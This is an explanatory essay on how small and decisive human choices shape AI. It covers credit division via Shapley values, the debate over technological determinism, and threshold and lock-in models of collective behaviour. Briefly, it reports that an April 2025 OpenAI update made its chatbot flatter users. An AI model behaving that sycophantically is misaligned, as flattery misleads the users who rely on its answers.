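# Small choices and decisive choices in steering AI: what researchers, companies, governments and citizens can each change

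## What is the claim, and what would it mean for small choices to matter as much as big ones?

Human decisions of very different sizes shape artificial intelligence (AI). A small one is an engineer's choice of how heavily a user's thumbs-up should count in training a chatbot. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added a signal of this kind to an update in April 2025, as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains. A government makes a much larger decision when it orders a company to cut off access to its newest model. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which then switched them off for everyone.

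Some people hold that decisions like the engineer's, made by very many people, shape what AI becomes as much as decisions like the government's. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds AI for the common good, calls AI "a human creation whose impact hinges on human choices" in *AI's development still depends on all of us*, and urges readers to ask their city councils and employers how they use it. Others think only a handful of people make the choices that matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that he was uncomfortable with decisions about AI "being made by a few companies, by a few people".

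The two men disagree less than the quotations suggest. Dhar concedes that most people now have no say in the choices, and Amodei regrets the concentration he describes. Both wish more people shaped AI, and much of their apparent dispute about who shapes it reflects that shared wish. The factual claim needs separate treatment and clear definitions.

A *small choice* is a decision by one person or office that would rarely change the overall outcome by itself. A vote is a small choice in this sense, even though elections are occasionally tied. A *decisive choice* is a single decision, by a person or small group, that does change the overall outcome by itself. Both definitions depend on which outcome is meant. The US order decided for less than three weeks who could use two models, but whether it changed anything lasting is a separate question. The weighting of one training signal matters little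 to the future of AI, but it matters a lot to how a particular chatbot treats its users that week. OpenAI concluded from its April update that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Who decides, and at what stage

The question involves four groups: researchers and engineers, the companies that employ them, governments, and citizens, who meet AI as users, neighbours and voters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, has a similar list of those whose decisions will shape AI's course: "developers, governments, communities, and individuals". These groups can influence a model at different points in its development.

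A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what it does. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few *frontier companies*, the ones that train the most capable models of their time, can afford. Their staff first collect text, images and sound from across the internet and decide what to filter out, while other workers label examples and rate answers. Axios' *In the AI revolution, humans make all the key choices* noted that low-paid people in developing countries usually do this work.

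The next stage is *pre-training*, in which the company runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which is why government policy on chips and data affects this stage so much. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving.

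*Post-training* turns that raw model into an assistant that behaves in a certain way. At OpenAI, engineers first train it on examples of ideal responses. They then have it answer prompts, score the answers with several reward signals (correctness, safety, whether users like them) and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Someone has to choose the signals and their relative weights. Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to it. If that is right, the stage with the most room for small choices has also become more important.

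Before *release*, the company joins the model to other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful content, and tests the result. OpenAI routinely runs automated tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety checks and an experiment with a small group of users before deciding whether to launch. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can later change or withdraw it, but a company that publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot withdraw them. Publication is therefore a better candidate for a decisive choice than most launches. The last stage is use. Almost a billion people were using such systems by early 2026, and developers feed their reactions into the next round of changes.

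### Three readings of "matter as much"

The claim that small choices matter as much as decisive ones runs together three different ideas.

On the *share reading*, all the small choices together explain as much of the outcome as the decisive ones do. This is a claim about the aggregate effect of small choices, meaning the difference that all choices of one kind make together. It doesn't imply that any one person's choice makes a difference. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) imagines ten people who each make a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, freely available. The first copy does all the damage, 10 million units of it, but if any one of the ten had held back, the other nine would still have caused the same harm. If we add a minister elsewhere who does equal damage alone with one signature, the ten small choices together have as large an effect as the decisive one, even though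 none of the ten made a difference individually and the minister's act didn't depend on choices like theirs.

On the *individual reading*, the claim is that one ordinary person's choice has an expected effect worth caring about. An expected effect is the size of a possible effect multiplied by its probability. The relevant effect is the marginal one, meaning the difference that one more small choice makes given what everyone else does. Suppose each of 100 engineers has a one in a thousand chance of catching a separate fault that would cause 10,000 units of harm. One engineer's afternoon of careful checking then prevents 10 units on average, which is a very good use of an afternoon if a unit is an injury. But all 100 engineers together prevent only 1,000 units on average, a trivial share if their chief executive alone makes a decision with a million units of harm at stake. In this company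 the individual reading holds but the share reading fails. The third reading also fails, provided the chief executive's decision neither arose from the engineers' work nor depended on it.

That third idea, the *dependence reading*, is that small choices produce, limit and carry out decisive ones. The June 2026 order is a good example. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, it became a shutdown for everyone only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the government lifted it after engineers had trained a new safeguard. Anthropic has an interest in presenting that safeguard as the reason the order was lifted. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the reversal as one of several abrupt changes in policy, so the safeguard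 may have mattered less than the sequence suggests. The Amazon report and the lack of a nationality check still support the dependence reading.

Dependence does not imply influence, however. An order might be carried out by ten thousand officials, each easy to replace and each under a supervisor who corrects mistakes. Without officials there would be no result. But if how diligently they all work changes that result by only a percent or two, and no one official's conduct changes it noticeably, then the dependence reading is true and the other two are false. People who argue that small choices are important often establish dependence and then write as though they had established one of the others.

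### Why "as much as" has no single answer

The share reading is closest to the claim's wording, but it has a problem that more evidence would not solve. Shares are clear when causes add up, as when one donor gives 30 and another gives 70, but laws and the people who follow them do not combine in this way.

In an invented example, a safety law that nobody complies with prevents 0 units of harm. Engineers and managers who take care without a law prevent 20, and the law and their care together prevent 100. One way to divide the 100 between the law, a decisive choice, and the many small choices to comply is to add the two causes one at a time and credit each with the improvement it brings. The split then depends on which is added first.

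| Order in which the causes are added | Credit to the law | Credit to compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Law first, then compliance | 0 | 100 |
| Compliance first, then law | 80 | 20 |
| Average of the two orders | 40 | 60 |

Crediting each cause with what would be lost without it does not help, because the credit may not add up to the total benefit. Without the law the harm prevented falls by 80, and without compliance it falls by 100, so the two causes get 180 units of credit for 100 units of benefit. Sempere shows that the total can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would still have had it without one of them, and by this test neither gets any credit.

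Epidemiologists face this problem when they divide a disease among its causes, because a cause's share can depend on the order in which the causes are counted. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* reports that smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together for 51.2%, which leaves 10.0% for dust when it is counted second. Counting dust first could have given a different split. The statisticians Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging over every possible order, and *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* recommends the same remedy.

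In game theory this average is called the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, records. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For the law and compliance there are only two orders, and the sums are short:

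- law: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 20) = 40
- compliance: ½ × (20 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 0) = 60

The shares always add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. These are good properties for a rule that divides credit, but the 60 does not prove that small choices matter more than decisive ones.

Alone, the law achieves 0 and compliance achieves 20, so 80 of the 100 units exist only because the two occur together. The Shapley value splits that 80 equally, so the whole gap between compliance's 60 and the law's 40 comes from what each would have achieved alone. But a law that nobody follows achieves nothing, or close to it, by definition. On this measure a law can therefore never earn more than compliance with it, and we learn little about legislatures or engineers from a result that was guaranteed in advance.

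Each party's share also depends on how the actors are counted. Suppose nine firms must comply, and a lapse by any one of them would let all the harm through. If each firm counts as a separate contributor, the law and the nine firms split the 80 units equally. The law's share drops from 40 to 8 and the firms' combined share rises to 92, with no change in what happened. (If each firm's care instead prevented its own separate ninth of the harm, the law would keep its 40.) In a similar case from Sempere, a charity's reminders bring 500,000 more people to a government's vaccination programme. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one actor, but for about 45,000 if it counts as ten indispensable agencies.

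A share of credit also doesn't tell anyone what to do next. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A joint project needs both sums and yields 15 units, while each could fund a separate project worth 10. Sempere favours the Shapley value here because it leads them to choose the separate projects, for a total of 20. If each instead counted all 15 units as their own impact, both would choose the joint project. The Shapley value gives good advice while both are still deciding. But once Bob has irrevocably paid into the joint project, Alice does more good by completing it, for 15 units, than by funding her own for 10, even though her Shapley share of the joint project is only 7.5. Engineers and officials are usually in Alice's position, because most other people have already made their choices. They need to know their marginal effect, which is what the individual reading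 of the claim is about.

Comparison is still possible. We can ask what would have happened if a particular law had failed, or if compliance with it had been half as good, and such questions sometimes have answers. They are narrower than "which mattered more?", and each needs a stated outcome and alternative. Even among small choices, a combined effect can be hard to divide into shares. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, combined changes that had each looked beneficial, and together they made the model flatter its users.

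### The rival views

Two other accounts of how technology develops compete with the claim. The first is that a few people and a few moments determine the outcome. Its supporters can accept the dependence reading, since every leader needs staff, but they have to reject the share reading, and they expect most individual efforts to make little difference in the end. Amodei gave this view some support in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, where he spoke of "a certain randomness" in how a few people come to lead the large AI companies. If those people lead by chance, and others would have chosen differently in their place, then a great deal depends on very few people.

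The other rival view is technological determinism, which holds that human choices can speed up or delay technology but not change its course. If this is right, a government that withdraws a model would change only when some developments happen, and an engineer who reweights a training signal might do the same. Small choices would then matter as much as decisive ones, because neither would change where AI ends up.

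## Is there a course to steer, or is the future of technology already fixed?

The fullest recent case for determinism about AI comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that works towards automating the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reject the idea that humanity steers technology as a captain steers a ship. They liken humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. The argument has five steps:

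1. Every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. This "tech tree" was there to be discovered, and nobody designed it.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, often in several places at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.
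3. Civilisations with no contact arrive at the same solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army.
4. Bans fail when nothing else can do the banned technology's job. Nuclear weapons spread despite international efforts to limit them, and attempts to restrict the printing press, industrial machinery and strong encryption also failed.
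5. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

The authors conclude that people can only hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They favour hastening it, for the sake of wealth and medical cures, and end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Mechanize gains if engineers believe the argument, which is a good reason to check it closely, though it doesn't make any step false.

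### What exactly would be fixed?

A technology's *existence* is fixed if somebody will eventually build it, whatever anyone chooses. Even then, its *timing*, its *form* (its design and purposes) and its *control* (who owns it and who sets the rules for its use) could each still depend on people's choices.

Without Bell, the world would very probably have had a similar telephone at about the same time, but his near-tie with Elisha Gray did not settle who would control the invention. Western Union owned the rights to Gray's version, and its legal fight with Bell's company cost millions of dollars before ending in Bell's favour in 1879, as Potter (2025) recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* Had the fight gone the other way, a telegraph company would have controlled the telephone.

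Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence than it looks, even for the claim that a technology's timing and form are fixed. Bell and Gray, who developed the telephone at nearly the same time, drew on the same knowledge and worked in the same country for the same market. This shows that swapping one inventor for another would have changed little. Inventors in a society that wanted, funded or taxed different things might still have built something different, or built it at a different time.

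Barnett and colleagues take this part of their case from the sociologist Robert Merton. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, credited the idea to a long line of predecessors, including William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, who listed some 150 independent discoveries in 1922. Merton held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The Mechanize essay relies heavily on the first condition. Barnett and colleagues would presumably answer that economic incentives meet the second, but incentives differ between societies and change with the law.

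Merton's account also allows individuals to affect when a discovery is made. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he described a scientific genius as equivalent to "a considerable array" of less talented scientists. Without the genius, others would still make the discovery, but it might take them longer.

### How common is simultaneous invention?

Lists of famous cases show that independent invention happens, but they don't show that it is usual. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that measure what share of all discoveries in a field were made independently by more than one person or group. Potter measured the same share for about 190 major inventions from a Wikipedia timeline. Clancy's and Potter's figures differ widely.

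| Sample | What counts as a multiple | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams working on closely related proteins at once | 2.9% | Clancy |
| US patents, applications from about 1996–2012 | Rival filings that led to a formal dispute over who was first | about 0.02% | Clancy |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | Any parallel description, attempt or success | 55% | Potter |
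| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | More than one success or near-success | 38% | Potter |

Importance probably explains most of the gap, because a problem that everyone can see is important attracts many people. Clancy illustrates the effect over time by assuming that the chance of somebody else publishing a given idea stays the same each year. At 3%, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At 10%, it is 0.90²⁰, or about 12%. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is robust, but the branches and twigs are not.

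Other scholars put the rate for important work higher. Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more independent teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's count is hard to reconcile with "almost all", although he admits he often had to guess whether two efforts were independent. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined 12,564 influential papers in *Is Science Inevitable?* and found that breakthroughs tend to come in groups. They count papers as multiples if each displaces the same earlier work in later citations. This is a looser standard than requiring the same result, as when two men found the same way to smelt aluminium. By the looser standard, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church made the same discovery about the limits of computation, although they expressed it in very different mathematical forms. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that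 funding and institutions shape how and when breakthroughs happen.

### Do separate societies converge?

Isolated civilisations are a better test in one respect, because they wanted different things. The Mechanize essay lists the wheel among the technologies that distant societies developed independently. But Drago (2025) points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never built carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, published his section-by-section rebuttal. Drago also has a business interest, as he co-founded a company that develops AI models loyal to individual users.

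Inventions also don't reliably follow their prerequisites in a set order. Asterisk describes a historical tech tree, with more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 links between them, which confirms that inventions build on one another. But people were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, and the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. The tree's maker warns that nobody can use it to predict the next big technology.

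A determinist can reply that every society eventually got the wheel. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, and it is, because it sets no deadline. It also confuses convergence, where societies invent the same thing independently, with diffusion, where they get it from others, as Mexico got carts from Spain. But diffusion helps the determinist too, because in a connected world one inventor is enough for everybody. A useful technology then stays absent only if everyone able to build it declines to. Premodern cases may therefore be a poor guide to the present, a concern that *No True Scotland* raises about its own examples.

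The twentieth century offers closer parallels. Clancy reports that during the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different branches of the subject, though they started from much the same mathematics. Around 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. *human agency at stake* summarises a reply to Mechanize by Ilija Lichkovski, who also holds that technological outcomes diverge.

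### Do bans always fail?

The world has stopped human cloning, and the United States nearly gave up nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues argue that these apparent counterexamples do not refute the fourth step. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same job for about the same money. They add that cloning would take decades or even centuries to bring much competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against the step.

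Both answers are reasonable, but they narrow the essay's claim. The essay starts by claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". After the two answers, the claim covers only technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages and have no good substitute. Drago noticed this narrowing and objects that the essay's authors can always decide afterwards that whatever people gave up was never decisive. His objection goes a little too far, since we can often tell in advance whether a technology has substitutes.

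However, societies can partly choose whether a technology has substitutes. Governments subsidised renewable energy while it could not compete, its costs fell as production grew, and it now competes with fossil fuels. A society that wants to restrict a technology can start by developing an alternative. The ban on cloning is weak evidence for either side, because it cost nobody anything for decades and so is a poor guide to a ban that would be expensive from its first year.

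The failed bans are also less alike than the essay suggests. Britain tried to keep industrial machinery to itself, not to prevent it from existing. Catholic monarchs wanted to control what people printed, and the US government wanted to control who could use strong encryption and to have a way of reading it. These cases show how hard it is to control something that others can easily copy. The American restrictions on encryption software failed within five years, which is a worrying precedent for controlling AI models whose weights anyone can download. It is a weaker precedent for controlling the training of frontier models, because the chips needed are much harder to copy than software.

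Nuclear weapons are Barnett and colleagues' best example, because they have no substitute and no treaty has abolished them. Yet only nine states have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Governments could not keep the bomb from existing, but they have strongly influenced who has it and what happens with it. Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating" a transformative technology may be possible.

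All these examples come from a world that coordinates badly. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a civilisation's capacity to act deliberately can itself grow, and that a more capable civilisation could choose which technologies to develop. This is a real gap in the argument, since past failures cannot show that better institutions would fail too. But institutions have usually taken generations to mature, and AI changes within months. Kulveit describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who are trying to make human labour worthless.

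### Is replacing people the only form AI can take?

The fifth step is about form, and here the essay offers an illustration where it needs evidence. The thousand robots show that replacement scales better *if* the robots work well and cheaply. Prospect's *AI’s biggest secret* (2025) argues that the direction is still open and names four choices:

- whether to pursue AI that matches people at almost everything, or tools that people use
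- whether to automate workers' tasks, or to give workers new tasks and abilities
- whether to build huge all-purpose models, or specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins
- whether countries, above all the United States and China, develop AI as rivals or partly in cooperation

The essay notes that the computer mouse and the hyperlink came from people who wanted machines to complement human abilities. It also gives reasons for the present direction that have little to do with physical limits. Technology companies already know how to make money from automation, and tax systems that take less from capital income than from income from work encourage employers to automate too much. If the essay is right about taxes, some of what Barnett and colleagues call "unavoidable economic incentives" come from laws that a parliament could amend.

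This shows that other forms are possible, but not that they would last once machines can do whole jobs better and more cheaply than people. Drago hopes that workers will pay for tools that keep them employable, and that having so many customers will help these tools improve quickly. But he based his case partly on the poor performance in 2025 of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and they have become much better since. Prospect's preference for specialised models is also less convincing now that all-purpose models have become expert in more fields. Mechanize has the stronger argument about the long-run pull towards automation.

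Mechanize's essay has a much weaker argument on control. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that human wages had a two in three chance of falling below subsistence level within a century. Mechanize answers that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale, so the wealth from automation will spread widely. Whether automation leaves most people rich or destitute would then depend on tax and welfare law, which voters and legislators can change. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author is sympathetic to determinism, criticizes the essay for giving no evidence that a highly automated world would be good by default.

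### When choices count

If the form and control of a technology are not fixed, people still have to decide when to try to change them. In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to change it in the right direction. By the time the effects are known, society has arranged itself around the technology, which makes it difficult or impossible to change.

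Van de Poel's *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* describes two ways to respond. People can try to foresee the effects early, for instance by consulting those whom a system will affect, and design accordingly. Or they can delay the point at which the technology becomes entrenched and use the time for small, supervised experiments, as medicine does with new drugs. Van de Poel leans towards experiment because some effects are impossible to foresee.

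An invented example shows when waiting is worth it. A benefits office must choose between two AI systems for assessing claims, and today it has a 60% chance of picking the better one. If it picks the wrong one, it will have to switch after reorganising its work, at a cost of 20 units. The expected cost of choosing now is therefore 0.4 × 20 = 8 units. A trial that reliably identifies the better system is worth running if it costs less than that. If switching later cost only 5 units, the trial would be worth at most 2, and the office might as well choose now and correct any mistake later.

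The early choices that need the most care are those that make later correction difficult, and they may not look important at the time. Examples include publishing a model's weights and letting a department lose the staff who could do its work without the system. The second may happen through dozens of separate decisions not to replace someone who leaves. This narrowing of later options by early events is called *path dependence*. Drago sees a similar window of opportunity in the economy as a whole, because companies have reason to build tools for ordinary people while those people still have wages to spend.

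However, different parts of AI pass through this window at different times. Chatbots are already widely used, but many schools, courts and hospitals are still deciding what to do with them. A choice made too late to change how companies train a model can still change how a hospital uses it.

### What a partly true determinism leaves open

The evidence for determinism is strongest on whether highly capable AI will ever exist. Such AI is valuable, many groups are pursuing it, and preventing it forever would take a lasting agreement among all of them. The evidence that its timing is fixed is weaker, and Mechanize itself assumes the timing can change, since it plans to hasten automation. People can bring forward what would have happened anyway, so the company can recruit for something it calls inevitable without contradicting itself, though Drago thinks otherwise. But if earlier AI would save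 lives through new medicines, as Barnett and colleagues believe, then the date matters a great deal, and if the dangers are large, so does the case for a later date.

Politics also affects the date. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of technology when competition between states is fiercer. Competition between companies also quickens the pace, as does the belief that a technology is inevitable. Van de Poel describes governments that invest heavily in AI because they fear competitors will do the same, and so help to bring about the race they feared. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that influential people's belief in determinism "has real consequences",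 whether or not technology drives history.

People can also change the order in which technologies arrive, even if all of them will arrive eventually. Drago's example is that people can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows. Similarly, researchers who develop defences against AI-assisted hacking before the attacks become common may prevent a lot of damage, even if the same technologies would exist in 50 years either way. This strategy is usually called *differential technological development*.

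Clancy's distinction between trunk and branches is probably the most useful part of this debate for one person deciding what to work on. An engineer who leaves a project that ten companies are racing to finish will hardly affect whether it gets finished, but may have far more influence on a safeguard that few others think worth building. Clancy suspects that progress is most fragile in work whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few people attempt it. Potter is less worried, since multiples were common on his list even though it includes inventions of that kind. He calls this weak evidence because he could not separate those inventions from ones whose value was obvious from the start.

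## How do small choices add up, and when do they cancel out?

The effect of a small choice depends largely on how other people respond, since they may ignore it, copy it or offset it. An engineer who builds a neglected safeguard makes a difference because nobody else was about to build it. On a crowded project, the same work might change nothing, or it might persuade a few colleagues to do the same, who then persuade others.

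### Independent choices

Suppose a million people each make one independent choice that is equally likely to move some outcome up or down by one unit. The choices rarely balance exactly, but the typical net change is only about 1,000 units, the square root of the number of choices. Almost all the choices cancel out, and the direction of the small remainder is random.

Now suppose that something they share, such as a bonus scheme, leads 50.5% of them to choose up and 49.5% to choose down. The expected net result is 1,000,000 × (0.505 − 0.495) = 10,000 units, ten times the typical size from chance alone. Only 5,000 people, or one in 200, have switched from down to up, and each switch moves the total by two units.

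| Number of choices | Typical net result of chance alone | Expected net result of a 50.5% lean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Nobody would notice a lean of this size in a team of 100. Across 100 million choices, its effect is a hundred times larger than that of random variation, because the effect of the lean grows in proportion to the number of choices, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

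This is why shared incentives, defaults and norms matter more than scattered effort. A campaigner who wants to add 10,000 units can persuade 5,000 people one at a time, or change a standard form so that one person in 200 fills it in differently. The software equivalent might be a popular programming tool that records an AI system's errors unless the developer turns the recording off. Whoever chooses that default may well regard the choice as routine.

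These totals depend heavily on people choosing independently. If there is no bonus scheme and the million people are split into 100 groups of 10,000, each following its own adviser, there are only 100 independent choices, each worth 10,000 units. The typical net result is then 10,000 × √100 = 100,000 units, which is ten times the effect of the bonus scheme, in a direction nobody can predict. Engineers who all take advice from the same few AI models may be in this position, since mistakes that used to cancel out would then push in the same direction.

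Totals and averages can also hide harm. If half of a country's hospitals trust an AI system slightly too much and the other half slightly too little, the average level of trust is right, but both mistakes harm patients. Choices cancel out in a useful sense only when an increase in one place makes up for the effects of an equal decrease in another.

Each person's choice has a small but certain effect as long as people don't respond to one another, because it adds one unit whatever the others do. Once people start watching what others choose, that effect is no longer certain.

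### Thresholds

Many people will act only after enough others have, and the number a person waits for is called their threshold. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, illustrated this with a crowd of 100 people in a square. Someone with little to lose from an arrest will join a riot early, while a respectable citizen waits until there are enough rioters to make joining safer.

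In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

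The general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% have joined by one step, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined by the next. The process stops when the share no longer changes.

A crowd with exactly one person at every threshold is artificial, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. The riot stops at about six people or fewer when the thresholds are close together, but nearly all 100 people join once the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes about 12.2. Both crowds have the same average threshold, so a survey of average willingness would not reveal which one was about to riot.

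Who happens to turn up also matters. Granovetter imagined a large city in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common, and let crowds of 100 form at random. Just over half of these crowds end with one rioter or none. In 37% of crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts. In about 14%, one person starts but nobody follows. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories.

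Granovetter thought the model would also fit strikes and the spread of new technologies. A teacher without a permanent post, for instance, will probably want to see more colleagues commit before striking. The outcome also depends on whose behaviour people notice. Someone with a threshold of 50% who weighed everyone equally would not join when 48 of 100 people had. But if those 48 include 15 of her 20 friends, and she counts friends double, she perceives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. When Granovetter's co-workers added friendships to computer simulations, the chain that had previously reached all 100 people usually stopped early, most often after a single rioter.

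People don't follow their thresholds exactly, which can help a movement get past a gap. Using the same model, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between crowds, and so easier to predict. As a hypothetical example, if each of the two people with threshold 2 in the crowd that stalled at one rioter had a 5% chance per minute of joining too soon, the probability that at least one would join within 20 minutes would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Everyone else would then join in turn. A single gap therefore probably stops fewer movements than Granovetter's example suggests.

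The difference one person makes still varies widely. In the stalled crowd, an organiser who persuades anyone to go second gains 99 participants, because two rioters are enough to restart the chain. If the two people with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 3 instead, the first recruit would add only one participant, and the second would add 98. People rarely know which of these positions they are in, which makes it harder to judge how much responsibility they bear.

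### A test with a committed minority

Scholars had suggested that a determined minority could overturn a convention once it reached a certain share of the group, with estimates ranging from 10% to 40%. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* with 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on one name.

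The researchers then added people who secretly worked for them and kept pushing a different name. They ran five trials, each with two groups, one with a committed minority below 25% and the other with a committed minority of 25% or more.

The smaller minorities all failed, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other participants used the new name. The larger ones all succeeded. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the new name, and with a minority of 31% everyone did. In one trial, a single extra activist made the difference between failure and success.

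This is good evidence that tipping points exist, because the researchers varied the size of the minority. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 25%, which Centola and colleagues do not expect to hold everywhere. In their model, people choose the name that their recent encounters suggest is most likely to succeed. The model correctly predicted 80% of participants' choices when it assumed that people remember about 9 to 13 encounters. If they remember more, the minority needed to tip the group is larger, though still well below half.

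The result applies best to choices between conventions of similar merit, such as two formats for reporting how an AI model performed in tests. An engineer gains by using whatever format colleagues use, just as the participants gained by matching names. Most disputed choices about AI are different, because one option costs more or a manager has forbidden it. People can also prefer the old convention for its own sake. When Centola and colleagues added this bias to their model, the minority needed to be only slightly larger, but they did not test this on people.

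Scale is another difficulty. A quarter of a 24-person team is six people, but a quarter of a profession with a million members is 250,000, and all of them would have to hold out while the majority penalised them for it. The researchers also created the committed minority in the experiment. Centola and colleagues warn that governments and organisations can plant such groups online, and cite research on people whom the Chinese government rewards for steering discussion on social media. Outside the laboratory, people in a movement seldom know how far they are from its tipping point. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* attributes the difficulty of predicting tipping points to a lack of experimental data for comparing rival models.

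### Increasing returns

A riot only becomes safer to join as it grows, but many technologies improve as more people use them. Users find faults, makers learn from experience, and other companies build compatible products. Economists call this *increasing returns*. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the width of the track. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use it.

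Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old machines wear out. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The following numbers are invented, but the structure is Arthur's:

- A buyer who prefers A starts by valuing A at 10 and B at 8.
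- A buyer who prefers B starts by valuing B at 10 and A at 8.
- Every sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for all later buyers.

At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead over B goes up and down like the lead of heads over tails in a series of coin tosses. Once A is 21 sales ahead, its extra sales have added 2.1 points to its value relative to B, which is more than the 2 points by which some buyers naturally prefer B. From then on everybody buys A. If B gets 21 sales ahead, B wins in the same way. This outcome, called *lock-in*, takes 441 sales on average with these numbers, and it happens even though neither technology was better to begin with and nobody was trying to bring it about.

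Before lock-in, every buyer who chooses A instead of B raises A's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. When A leads by d sales, its chance of winning is (21 + d)/42, and choosing A instead of B raises d by two, which adds 2/42. After lock-in, one buyer's choice no longer affects which technology wins.

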